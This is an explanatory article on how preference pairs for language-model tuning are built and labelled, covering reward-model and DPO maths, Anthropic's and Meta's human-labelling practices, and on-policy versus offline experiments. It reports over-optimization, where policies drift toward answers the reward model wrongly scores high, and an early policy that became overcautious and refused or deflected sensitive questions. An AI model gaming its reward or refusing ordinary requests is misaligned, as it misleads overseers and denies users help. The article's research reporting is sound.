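# Close comparisons from the current model or easy constructed pairs: which preference data trains language models better

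## Two ways to make a preference pair, and what one label tells

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model using comparisons between answers. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate given answers. Each comparison is called a preference pair and consists of two answers to one prompt, with the better one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

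Comparing two answers is easier than grading one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may be quite sure which of two answers is more accurate. The rater can be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that developers use to score or compare answers.

Developers have two broad ways to make preference pairs. They can draw two fresh answers from the policy and ask a rater which is better. The answers in this kind of pair, called a frontier pair, are often close in quality, which makes the rater's job hard. Developers can also make a constructed pair, in which they already expect one answer to be better, for instance by taking the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected answer from a small one. A constructed pair may not need a rater.

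Researchers disagree about which kind improves a model more. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which large differences in quality helped training and two in which moderate differences did. A scoring model trained only on easy pairs may also be of little use later for ranking a strong model's close answers.

### How a pair becomes a training signal

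Most methods rest on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how raters choose. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Each answer's chance of winning depends only on the gap, which is the difference between the two scores. A bigger gap makes the verdict more predictable. When the scores are equal, both answers are equally likely to win, and each extra point of gap multiplies the odds in favor of the better answer by about 2.7.

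A reward model is a model that developers train on preference pairs so that it can give any answer a score. For each pair, training tries to shrink

reward model loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The penalty is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one, and it grows when the order is wrong. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes that since the loss depends only on differences between scores, it determines the scores only up to an added constant. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

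Developers use the finished reward model in best-of-n, where they sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score. They also use it in PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the policy on its own answers according to their scores. Both methods can cause over-optimization, in which the answers shift toward ones the reward model scores incorrectly, and the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

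Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs directly. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to the prompt, and π₀(y) for the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before the training. Then

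DPO loss = −log σ( β·log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β·log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] ).

This is the reward model loss again, with β·log[π(y)/π₀(y)] in the place of the score. In words: the policy should raise the chosen answer's probability, relative to where it started, by more than the rejected answer's. The constant β controls how far the policy may move from the reference, and the quantity that stands in for the score is the implicit reward, r̂(y). Each training step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen answer and pushes down that of the rejected answer, with a strength proportional to

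gradient weight = σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)).

So the push is hardest on pairs that the policy orders wrongly. At the start, when the policy and reference are identical, every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight drops to about 0.02 if the implicit reward favours the chosen answer by 4 points, and rises to about 0.98 if it favours the rejected answer by 4 points. The weight doesn't depend on the true gap between the answers, so a wrong label pushes the policy as hard as a right one would, and harder if the policy had the order right.

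### Who wrote the answers, and how far apart they are

Discussions of preference data often conflate who wrote the answers in a pair with how much the answers differ in quality. Answers are on-policy if they come from the policy as it stands at that point in training, and off-policy if other models, people or an earlier version of the policy wrote them. Frontier pairs are typically on-policy and close in quality, while constructed pairs are typically off-policy and far apart, so an experiment that swaps one kind for the other changes both properties at once.

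Both on-policy and off-policy data can contain close or easy pairs. For on-policy data, *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) lists plain sampling and a scheme that draws eight answers and pairs the best with the worst. For off-policy data, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses a pool of 30 open-weight models as generators, the models that write answers for a preference dataset. One of its selection rules selects answers that are likely to be the best in the pool, so it often compares two strong ones. Another always takes the answer from Qwen3 32B as chosen and the answer from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B as rejected.

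| | Close in quality | Far apart in quality |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Two plain samples from the current policy | Best and worst of eight samples from the current policy |
| Off-policy | Two strong answers from a pool of 30 other models | Qwen3 32B's answer over Qwen3 0.6B's |

Pairs with a wide quality gap can still take a lot of labelling. Finding the best and worst of eight samples requires scoring all eight, while a plain pair requires scoring only two. The Qwen pair needs no labelling because the order comes from the choice of generators, but the small model occasionally gives the better answer, and those pairs are labelled the wrong way round. On-policy pairs can also have a wide gap. On a maths problem, for example, two samples from the same policy may be a correct solution and a wrong one.

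Who or what wrote the answers also matters because it affects coverage, which is how well a dataset includes the answers the best policy would give. Two datasets can have the same quality gaps between paired answers but very different coverage.

### The price of a close call

Suppose one answer leads another by a gap of 4. Since σ(4) = 0.982, the better answer wins 98.2% of comparisons, and a single label nearly always gets the order right. (Human labellers of real assistants' answers agree with one another much less often than that.) At a gap of 0.2, the better answer wins only 55% of comparisons. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a binary choice conveys the direction of a preference but not its strength. A single label therefore can't show whether the gap is wide or narrow, and it takes repeated labels to tell the difference.

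The close pair needs about 270 labels for the majority to favor the better answer 95% of the time. With n labels, the share of votes for the better answer averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. For that 95%, the gap between 0.55 and 0.5 has to equal 1.645 standard deviations, which gives n = (1.645 × 0.5 / 0.05)², or about 270.

The figure is optimistic because it assumes the labels are independent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence, transitive preferences and a single scalar score among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, and warns that they often fail in practice. For example, an LLM judge biased toward long answers will bring the same bias to all 270 labels.

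In DPO, noisy labels partly cancel each other out. At the start of training, 55 of every 100 labels on the close pair push the policy one way and 45 push it back with equal force, for a net effect of 10 labels. For a pair with a gap of 4, the net effect is 96 labels.

### Why the closest pair is not the most informative

Developers usually want a rule that carries over to new answers, though, rather than the order of one particular pair. A label is therefore useful to the extent that it improves the estimate of that rule. In the simplest case, close pairs are not the most useful by this measure, even though their labels are the hardest to predict.

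Let the score of an answer be w·f, where f is some feature of the answer and w is one weight that all pairs share. Two answers whose features differ by d have a gap of w·d, and the better one wins with probability p = σ(w·d). The standard measure of what a label adds to the estimate of w is the Fisher information. Here it is the square of the rate at which p changes with w, which is d·p·(1−p), divided by the variance of the label, which is p·(1−p). The result is d²·p·(1−p). With units in which the true weight is 1, d is the same number as the gap x, and

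information per label = x²·σ(x)·(1−σ(x)).

After n labels, the standard error of the estimated weight is roughly 1/√(n × this quantity). The last column below gives the number of labels needed to reduce the standard error to 10% of the weight.

| Gap x | Better answer wins | Information per label | Labels for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.01 | about 10,100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | about 510 |
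| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | about 230 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.28 | about 350 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 | about 4,700 |

The factor σ(x)·(1−σ(x)) measures how unpredictable the label is, and it is largest at a gap of zero. But the factor x² is zero there, because the verdict hardly depends on the weight when two answers hardly differ in the feature. At a gap of 8, the less favored answer wins only about once in 3,000 labels, so even a long run of labels looks much the same whether the weight is 1 or 2. The product of the two factors peaks at a gap of about 2.4. A gap somewhat wider than that loses relatively little information, since a gap of 4 keeps nearly two thirds of the maximum, while a gap of 0.2 keeps about 2%.

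The formula is standard in the statistics of experimental design. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* (Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2006) gives the information matrix for logistic regression, the statistical model behind Bradley-Terry, and the matrix's entry for the slope has exactly this form. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) contrasts logistic regression with ordinary linear regression, where the best experiment puts all its measurements at the two extremes of the range. In logistic regression, the best points lie inside the range if it is wide enough.

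The best design depends on the parameters that the experiment is meant to estimate. Khuri and colleagues treat this dependence as the central problem of the field. *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model*, by Graßhoff and Schwabe, shows that the best comparisons change substantially with the underlying utilities. A gap of 2.4 describes how often raters agree on the winner, not the texts themselves. If raters become twice as consistent, so that w doubles, the ideal pair is half as far apart in the feature.

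### When answers differ in more than one way

The calculation assumes that all pairs differ along the same direction, so that a bigger difference between two answers always means a bigger gap in score, but real answers differ in many respects at once. Suppose the score is accuracy plus warmth, with equal weights, and one answer leads by 2 points on accuracy while the other leads by 2 on warmth. The gap is then zero, so under the one-weight formula the label carries no information. Yet the label is evidence of how raters trade accuracy against warmth, and a few hundred such labels would measure that trade-off well.

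Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the general version for reward models. Each label contributes p·(1−p) times a matrix built from the differences between the two answers on all features. With a single feature, this reduces to d²·p·(1−p), as calculated above. They conclude that good comparisons combine varied feature differences with moderate differences in reward, and remark that a match between a world chess champion and a beginner reveals little about either player.

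Feng and colleagues reach the same two factors for any way of sampling answers, with gradients of the reward in place of fixed features. They advise comparing answers that are similar in quality but have very different gradients. These requirements conflict only if answers vary in quality alone. A close pair can meet both when its answers are equally good for different reasons. But wide pairs that all differ in the same way leave undetermined any feature on which the chosen and rejected answers match.

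Experiments fit this picture reasonably well. Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which pairs to label, on two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with answers from three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. One rule took the pairs that the current reward model scored closest together, and another took those it scored furthest apart. For the same number of labels, both gave worse rankings of new answers and worse best-of-500 picks than a rule that maximises the determinant of the information matrix. Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and, for half of the prompts, drew one answer from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference model and the other from a version pulled back towards it. In a second round of training, this gave a higher average reward than plain sampling (−9.80 against −10.16) and less drift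 from the reference model. In both papers, however, a reward model labelled the pairs in place of human raters, and Feng and colleagues had it do so as Bradley-Terry prescribes. The results therefore support the theory when its main assumption holds, but they don't test it with human raters.

The number of labels a developer can afford also matters. Pukdee and colleagues studied pairs in which the chosen answer is the best of N samples. A larger N widens the gaps, but it also concentrates the data on fewer kinds of comparison, so middling answers are rarely compared with each other. On synthetic data, a large N worked better when labels were scarce. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 did as well or better, and at 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to 10 percent higher than that of N = 8. On real prompts, with answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the advantage of wide pairs faded as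 labels increased but did not reverse. There, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though they took twice as much computation to generate. The rater was again a reward model that always picked the answer it scored highest, so wide pairs did not benefit from cleaner labels. With fallible raters, their advantage would probably be larger.

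## Human labels on the newest model's answers: Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2

Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 did much to make frontier pairs standard in preference tuning. Both companies paid people to compare answers in rounds, and drew each round's answers from recent versions of the policy. Both found that their reward models predicted the labels less accurately when the two answers were good or close in quality, but they kept collecting new labels.

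### Anthropic's weekly refresh

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic hired crowdworkers to chat with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker saw two answers, from the same model or two different ones, and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In a separate "red-teaming" task, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful answer.

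The helpfulness data came in three stages. Anthropic first collected 44,000 comparisons of answers from a model trained to act as if a prompt of good example dialogues preceded every conversation. It then trained a reward model on these comparisons and collected another 52,000 using best-of-n, in which the reward model picks the best of several sampled answers, usually 16. The last 22,000 comparisons, collected over about five weeks, used answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Roughly every week, Anthropic added the new comparisons to the old ones, retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch, and deployed the new policy to the workers. It deployed several snapshots at once, partly because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied.

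The reason for the refresh was over-optimization. Bai and colleagues split their earlier data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other to score it independently. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the independent one did. Bai and colleagues attributed the gap to a lack of data on high-scoring answers, which are the kind a well-trained policy produces.

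A second test gave a similar result. When Anthropic's researchers kept only the pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, the reward model's accuracy fell, and raising the threshold lowered it further. They offer three reasons: telling sophisticated answers apart takes more skill, the training data holds few such answers, and two high-scoring answers tend to be close. Fresh data directly fixes only the shortage of good answers, which may be why the problem shrank less than one might hope. The final reward model, trained on all the data, matched the worker's choice on 74% of test pairs from the first stage, 70% of the best-of-n pairs and 67% of the pairs from the refreshed policies.

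Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with the fresh labels, but those policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two policies with the same settings and the same amount of data. One used the 44,000 first-stage comparisons, and the other used a mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each stage. Crowdworkers again preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

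This is good evidence that answers from improved models are worth labelling, but it doesn't isolate the effect of freshness. A third of the mixture came from best-of-n, so some of the gain may be due to better answers rather than on-policy ones. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their workers improved during the project. Both datasets consisted of human-labelled samples, so the experiment doesn't show how either would compare with constructed pairs. The result does fit an explanation based on coverage. Both policies started from the kind of model that wrote the first-stage answers, so those answers were close to on-policy at first and became less so during training. The later answers were closer to what the policies produced by the end.

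Poor coverage in the red-teaming data made an early policy overcautious. Workers always continued the conversation with the more harmful answer, so the dataset had almost no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. The policy learned to answer any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed slight displeasure. Its harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the reward model's training data, where a refusal was about the best answer available.

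On about 320 test pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. If all pairs had the same gap and both raters were equally reliable, each would pick the better answer about 75% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.1. Raters probably do worse on close answers, because Anthropic had already discarded every comparison in which the worker gave the weakest available preference. However, the 320 pairs may have been unusually hard, since the reward model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set. Anthropic had selected its workers by how well they wrote and conversed, and did not filter them on agreement. It did not expect them to check facts, and they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, an error that more labels of the same kind would not correct.

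### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Meta worked on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1.4 million human comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. Raters wrote a prompt and chose between two answers. To make the answers more varied, Meta took them from two variants of its model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The pairs are still roughly on-policy, but their answers probably differ more than two samples from one model at a fixed temperature would.

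Raters also had to state how strongly they preferred the answer they chose: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta used these ratings in the training of its reward models by adding a margin m to the usual loss:

reward model loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m ).

The margin is larger for stronger preferences. In the larger of the two versions Meta tried, it was 3 for "significantly better" and 2, 1 and 0 for the successively weaker ratings. With a margin of 3, a chosen answer that leads by 3 points gets the same penalty as a tie would without the margin. If the two scores are equal, the training push on the pair is 0.95 instead of 0.5. The margin therefore makes the reward model learn more from pairs where the preference is clear.

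The margin helped a little. For helpfulness, the larger margin raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on "negligibly better" pairs fell slightly, from 54.5% to 54.3%. A smaller margin, ranging from 1 down to 0, raised overall accuracy from 62.5% with no margin to 63.0%. The margin also pushed the scores toward two extremes, which Meta flagged as a possible problem for PPO.

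Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The table gives the share of held-out pairs on which each final model agreed with the rater. The last column converts the helpfulness figures into Bradley-Terry gaps, assuming that all disagreements come from noise in the labels.

| Rater's verdict | Helpfulness | Safety | Gap that would give the helpfulness figure |
|---|---|---|---|
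| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% | 1.4 |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% | 0.7 |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% | 0.4 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% | 0.2 |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% | |

The overall helpfulness figure is lower than the figure for "better", so at least a third of the test pairs must have had one of the two weakest ratings. That share was rising as improved policies gave raters two good answers to choose from. From batch to batch, "negligibly better" ratings became much more common and "significantly better" ratings became rarer.

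### Why accuracy falls, and why both companies still wanted fresh data

Part of the fall in accuracy comes from noise in the human labels. The test measures agreement with a single human label, which is so noisy on close pairs that even a perfect reward model might score no better than Meta's did in the lowest band. The rest of the fall comes from the reward model's own errors. A scoring error of half a point rarely matters if one answer leads by 3 points, but it can easily reverse the order of answers that are 0.2 apart. Accuracy figures alone can't separate these two causes. That would require several independent labels on each close pair, to see how often people agree.

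A wide gap between two answers is easy to detect only for a reward model that has learned the relevant quality. Meta's safety reward model got only 64.6% of the "significantly better" pairs in the helpfulness data right, while the helpfulness model got 80.7%.

Meta gathered new comparisons from its latest models before each round of tuning because the policy kept changing. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on kinds of answers absent from its training. Sampling from the old and new policies together also let Meta check, with no extra work, that the new one hadn't got worse. The argument for fresh data is plausible, but Meta published no run without it, so Anthropic's smaller experiment is the better evidence. Meta also kept off-policy data in the mix, namely public datasets of answers from other models and people, having seen no loss from it.

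The argument for fresh answers concerns which model produced them, and it doesn't imply that the closest pairs are best. Both companies favored clearer comparisons. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences, and Meta gave extra weight to the strongest, arguing that accuracy on distinct answers matters most for improving the policy. Meta offered no experiment to support this claim, though the claim agrees with the calculation that very close pairs carry little information about a shared scoring rule.

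*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta filtered out pairs with similar answers and dropped Llama 2's margin term because its benefit had faded as the dataset grew. For some prompts, annotators also edited the chosen answer to improve it, which gave a three-way ranking of edited, chosen and rejected answers. An edited answer and its original form a constructed pair, so annotators were increasing the difference in quality between answers as well as judging it.

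### What human comparisons cost now

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how long people take to compare close answers from strong models, or how often they agree with each other. Most of the available figures are for small models or for pairs of answers from different models, and some of the most favorable figures come from filtered data.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA collected over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, with three to five per pair. Science and coding questions went to people with relevant degrees or work experience. Agreement was 0.89 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But NVIDIA computed this after keeping only the three verdicts per pair that agreed most and removing pairs on which even those three were far apart. Each pair's answers also came from two different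 models, out of a pool of 17 with 2 to 340 billion parameters, so many pairs must have had a wide gap in quality.

Earlier datasets suggest how much such filtering can matter. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes NVIDIA's previous dataset, reports that agreement was low at first and that kappa for helpfulness ratings reached 0.706 after similar filtering and the removal of untrusted annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) used the individual annotations and found a kappa of 0.389 for preferences in HelpSteer2 and 0.268 in another dataset, MultiPref. The two HelpSteer2 figures are not strictly comparable, since 0.706 is for ratings of single answers and 0.389 is for the difference between two ratings. Still, a developer should not expect raw labels to reach 0.89.

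*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a measurement on true frontier pairs. Annotators compared two samples from the same model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on deliberately hard questions about long documents. Each comparison took an average of seven minutes (419 seconds). Four annotators judged the same 100 items and reached a kappa of 0.47 (Fleiss's version, for more than two raters). If the choices were split evenly between two options, that means any two annotators agreed about 73% of the time.

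Comparing professional work takes far longer. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on real tasks from many occupations, experts in each occupation compared finished work by models and by people. A comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Judgments in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute each, or about six minutes when evaluators also explained their reasoning aloud.

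Even cheap judgments become expensive if a developer wants reliable ones. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) paid raters $12 an hour to compare chatbot answers. Each pair of texts took 79 seconds, so one judgment cost about 26 cents. A single rater's scores had a reliability of only 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reaching 0.74, which Broukhim and colleagues call near good, took about nine raters and so cost about $2.40 per pair. At the same rate, the 270 labels needed to settle the order of two answers with a gap of 0.2 would cost about $71. At the pace of the GDPval experts, that many labels would take more than 270 hours.

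How often labelers disagree depends on what they are asked as well as on the answers they judge. In *MKA* (2026), another test of professional work, three experts per task checked each result against a list of objective criteria, such as whether a computed value was correct. Any two experts gave the same pass or fail verdict 99.8% of the time. A developer who can break a comparison into checks like these may get consistent labels even for strong answers, but that won't work for qualities such as tone or judgment.

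Model labels are far cheaper than human ones. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that human preference data costs $1.30 to $1.55 per pair, based on the labor cost of an earlier dataset. That is roughly 70 to 150 times the 1 to 2 cents for a pair that one model wrote and another labelled. But model labels are a less certain substitute for human ones on close pairs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that the scores of reward models and LLM judges tracked human ratings of open-ended answers much less well when the answers were similar in quality.

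People may also provide more useful data by critiquing answers than by choosing between them. CH-Wang and colleagues asked their annotators to mark the passages they liked or disliked in each answer and to say why, which raised the time per pair only from 419 to 455 seconds. The Llama model then rewrote its own answer to fix the complaints, and the rewrite became the chosen answer, with the original as the rejected one. Human judges rated a policy trained on 277 of these pairs 147 Elo points higher than one trained on 277 plain comparisons, which amounts to winning about 70% of the time. The rewrite policy had an extra first step of training, in which it learned to imitate the rewrites, but that step alone brought no improvement over the original model. The human ratings rest on only 263 comparisons spread over seven models, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, although a GPT-4 judge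 found an even larger one.

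## Fresh samples against fixed datasets: the controlled experiments

Anthropic's comparison of older and newer answers couldn't separate the effect of freshness from that of quality. From 2024 on, researchers replaced human raters with reward models and LLM judges, which made it cheap to train the same policy several times and change only the source of the answers. In most of these experiments, training on fresh on-policy answers worked better than training on a fixed dataset. The main exception is that weak policies often learn more from other models' answers. The experiments are much weaker evidence about close pairs, because most of the researchers chose on-policy pairs with a wide gap between the two answers.

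### When the policy rarely gives a good answer

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that the value of fresh sampling depends on how often the policy already gives good answers. They set up tasks in which an answer's true quality depended only on its length, so that they could measure quality exactly. In one task, the shortest answer was best, but the starting policy rarely gave very short answers. In another, the best answer had the average length in the dataset, which the policy already produced often.

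They trained the policy with PPO and varied how stale its samples were. In each round the policy wrote between 64 and 256 answers and then learned from them 64 at a time, so in the larger rounds the last answers it learned from came from a version a few updates old. With fresher samples, the policy learned more quickly to give short answers, but in the average-length task staleness made almost no difference. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on ordinary instructions also did better with fresher samples. Its reward model learned from pairs of samples, one pair per prompt, that were not selected for a wide gap.

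Training on the same answers several times did less harm than training on stale ones. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, probably because it limits the influence of answers whose probability has changed a lot since the policy generated them.

Tajwar and colleagues also tested whether it helps to push down bad answers. On fixed datasets, they compared DPO with supervised training on the chosen answers alone. DPO did much better when short answers were best, and the two methods tied when average-length answers were best. But DPO only has to widen the gap in likelihood between the two answers, so both can become less likely. This happened with the small Pythia model, and the freed probability went to answers outside the pair. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a dataset that paired answers from different models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the chosen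 answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the larger model and the greater difference between the answers in each pair. If they are right, constructed pairs have an advantage here, but the two runs differed in too many ways to establish that.

Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh sampling and pushing down bad answers worked best together. In an on-policy version of DPO, the policy generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and a higher-scoring answer became the chosen one. This version beat both ordinary DPO and PPO on the tasks where good answers were rare. The experiment did not vary the gap between the answers in each pair, so it doesn't show whether close or distant samples work better.

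### Replacing one answer in the pair at a time

If fresh pairs help, the benefit could come from the chosen answer, the rejected answer or both. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy chosen and rejected answers on maths problems, using two models from the Chinese company Baichuan with 13 and 33 billion parameters. For the on-policy answers, the 33B model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst, using the official solution as a reference. Dropping problems where all eight were about equally good or bad left 5,826 pairs, all with a deliberately wide gap in quality. The off-policy chosen answers were the official solutions, and the off-policy rejected answers came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model.

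The table shows the percentage of problems on which GPT-4 gave full marks, which required a correct answer and correct working. SuperCLUE is a separate maths test that was not used in training.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 25.7 | 79.5 | 6.0 | 46.3 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 29.9 | 80.2 | 7.9 | 52.8 |
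| Official solution | On-policy | 29.2 | 72.2 | 4.8 | 47.9 |
| On-policy | Qwen | 28.2 | 74.8 | 4.3 | 41.2 |
| Official solution | Qwen | 28.6 | 80.2 | 3.2 | 39.5 |

The table's 33B results don't support Yan and colleagues' conclusion that any off-policy data weakens DPO. With 2,000 MATH test problems, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the four training sets are hard to tell apart on that test. On SuperCLUE, wholly off-policy pairs tied with wholly on-policy ones, and only the mixed pairs clearly lowered the score. One of the two mixtures pairs an official solution with the policy's own wrong answer, which is a common recipe for maths training.

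The 13B model shows a clearer advantage for "on-policy" pairs, but Yan and colleagues took the answers in those pairs from the 33B model because the 13B model wrote too few good ones. They argue that the two models' outputs are nearly alike, since both learned from the same data, but their measurements suggest otherwise. The 33B model gave the tokens of its chosen answers an average probability of about 0.70, while the 13B model gave the same tokens about 0.40. The 13B model gave the official solutions and Qwen's answers a little under 0.20. So the pairs that helped the 13B model most came from a stronger, related model, whose answers it gave a higher probability than those from the other sources.

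To explain the harm from off-policy data, Yan and colleagues look at how strongly the DPO loss reacts to small changes in the two answers' probabilities:

reaction to π(rejected) / reaction to π(chosen) = π(chosen) / π(rejected), ignoring signs.

This ratio grows as the rejected answer becomes rarer. Training then consists more and more of suppressing rejected answers, and the freed probability moves to answers outside the dataset. The problem starts sooner with off-policy rejected answers because they are already rare when training begins.

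This account has two weaknesses. First, DPO pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected answer's down, and an appendix to *3D-Properties* finds pushes of similar size on individual tokens. Second, the measured declines don't correspond to the results. In the 33B model, the rejected answers' log-probability per token fell by 0.07 when official solutions were preferred over the model's own answers and by 0.08 when they were preferred over Qwen's, yet the two runs ended eight points apart on SuperCLUE.

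### How often the answers need refreshing

A policy moves away from its starting point during training, so even a dataset of its own answers gradually becomes off-policy. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much this hurts performance in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied only how often the model generating the answers received the policy's latest weights. It received them after every update in online training, after every 5, 10 or 100 updates in "semi-online" training, and never in offline training, where all the answers came from the starting policy. They also ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same prompt.

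All the pairs had a wide gap between the chosen and rejected answers. For maths problems, the chosen answer was a random correct one and the rejected answer a random incorrect one. For ordinary user requests, a reward model scored several answers; the highest-scoring was chosen and the lowest-scoring rejected.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
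|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | | |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | | | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The maths columns show the percentage of correct answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's, and adjusts the score for answer length. Arena-Hard is a similar test with 500 difficult prompts.

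Offline DPO brought roughly half the improvement of online DPO on all four tests. In maths, refreshing every 100 updates, or every 6,400 problems, was enough to get the whole benefit. That matters for developers who use human raters, because they can't collect new labels after every update. It also makes Anthropic's weekly schedule look reasonable. Training on user requests needed more frequent refreshes. An interval of 100 updates made it unstable, and the Arena-Hard scores suggest that even 10 was too long.

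In the maths comparison, Lanchantin and colleagues also updated DPO's reference model in the online and semi-online runs, which lets the policy move further from its starting point, but kept it fixed in the offline run. For user requests, the reference model stayed fixed in every run and the advantage of fresh answers was just as large, so the advantage can't come only from updating the reference model. The reward model gave long answers higher scores, and answers grew longer in the online and semi-online runs, so part of the gain on user requests may come from length. AlpacaEval's correction for length should remove some of that effect.

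Fresh sampling also wastes some of the attempts it generates. A maths problem gives a usable pair only if the policy gets it right on some attempts and wrong on others. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped the other problems, which in one run were about half the maths problems in each batch.

### The coverage argument

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses coverage to explain mathematically why a policy's latest answers should be more useful than its first ones. Suppose raters like answers that cite a source. The starting policy includes a citation in 1 of every 1,000 answers, while the best policy would include one in half of its answers. If developers draw pairs of answers from the starting policy, only about 0.2% of the pairs contain one answer with a citation and one without, so about two of every 1,000 labels provide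 any information about the raters' taste for citations. With pairs from the best policy, about 500 would.

Kim and colleagues express this as a coverage number C. For each feature of the answers, they divide its variance under the best policy by its variance under the policy that writes the data. C is the largest of these ratios. In the example, the variances are 0.25 and about 0.001, so C is about 250. A feature's variance also determines how much two random answers differ on it, which is d² in the formula for the information in a label. Most pairs therefore hardly differ on a poorly covered feature.

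Kim and colleagues prove that, with a fixed dataset of n labelled pairs, no learning method can in the worst case bring the error below roughly √(C/n), where C is larger when the dataset's coverage is poorer. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about C/ε² labels. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and poorer coverage increases the number needed in proportion to C.

Fresh sampling removes most of that multiplication. The first batch comes from the starting policy, so it has the same poor coverage. But if it is large enough, it moves the policy somewhat closer to the best one. The new policy gives the rare, good kind of answer more often, so the next batch has better coverage and allows a more accurate update. If r is the policy's distance from the best policy, the rule for one round is approximately

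(next r)² = constant × C(r) / batch size,

where C(r) is the worst coverage number of any policy at distance r or less. It is never higher than e^(2r).

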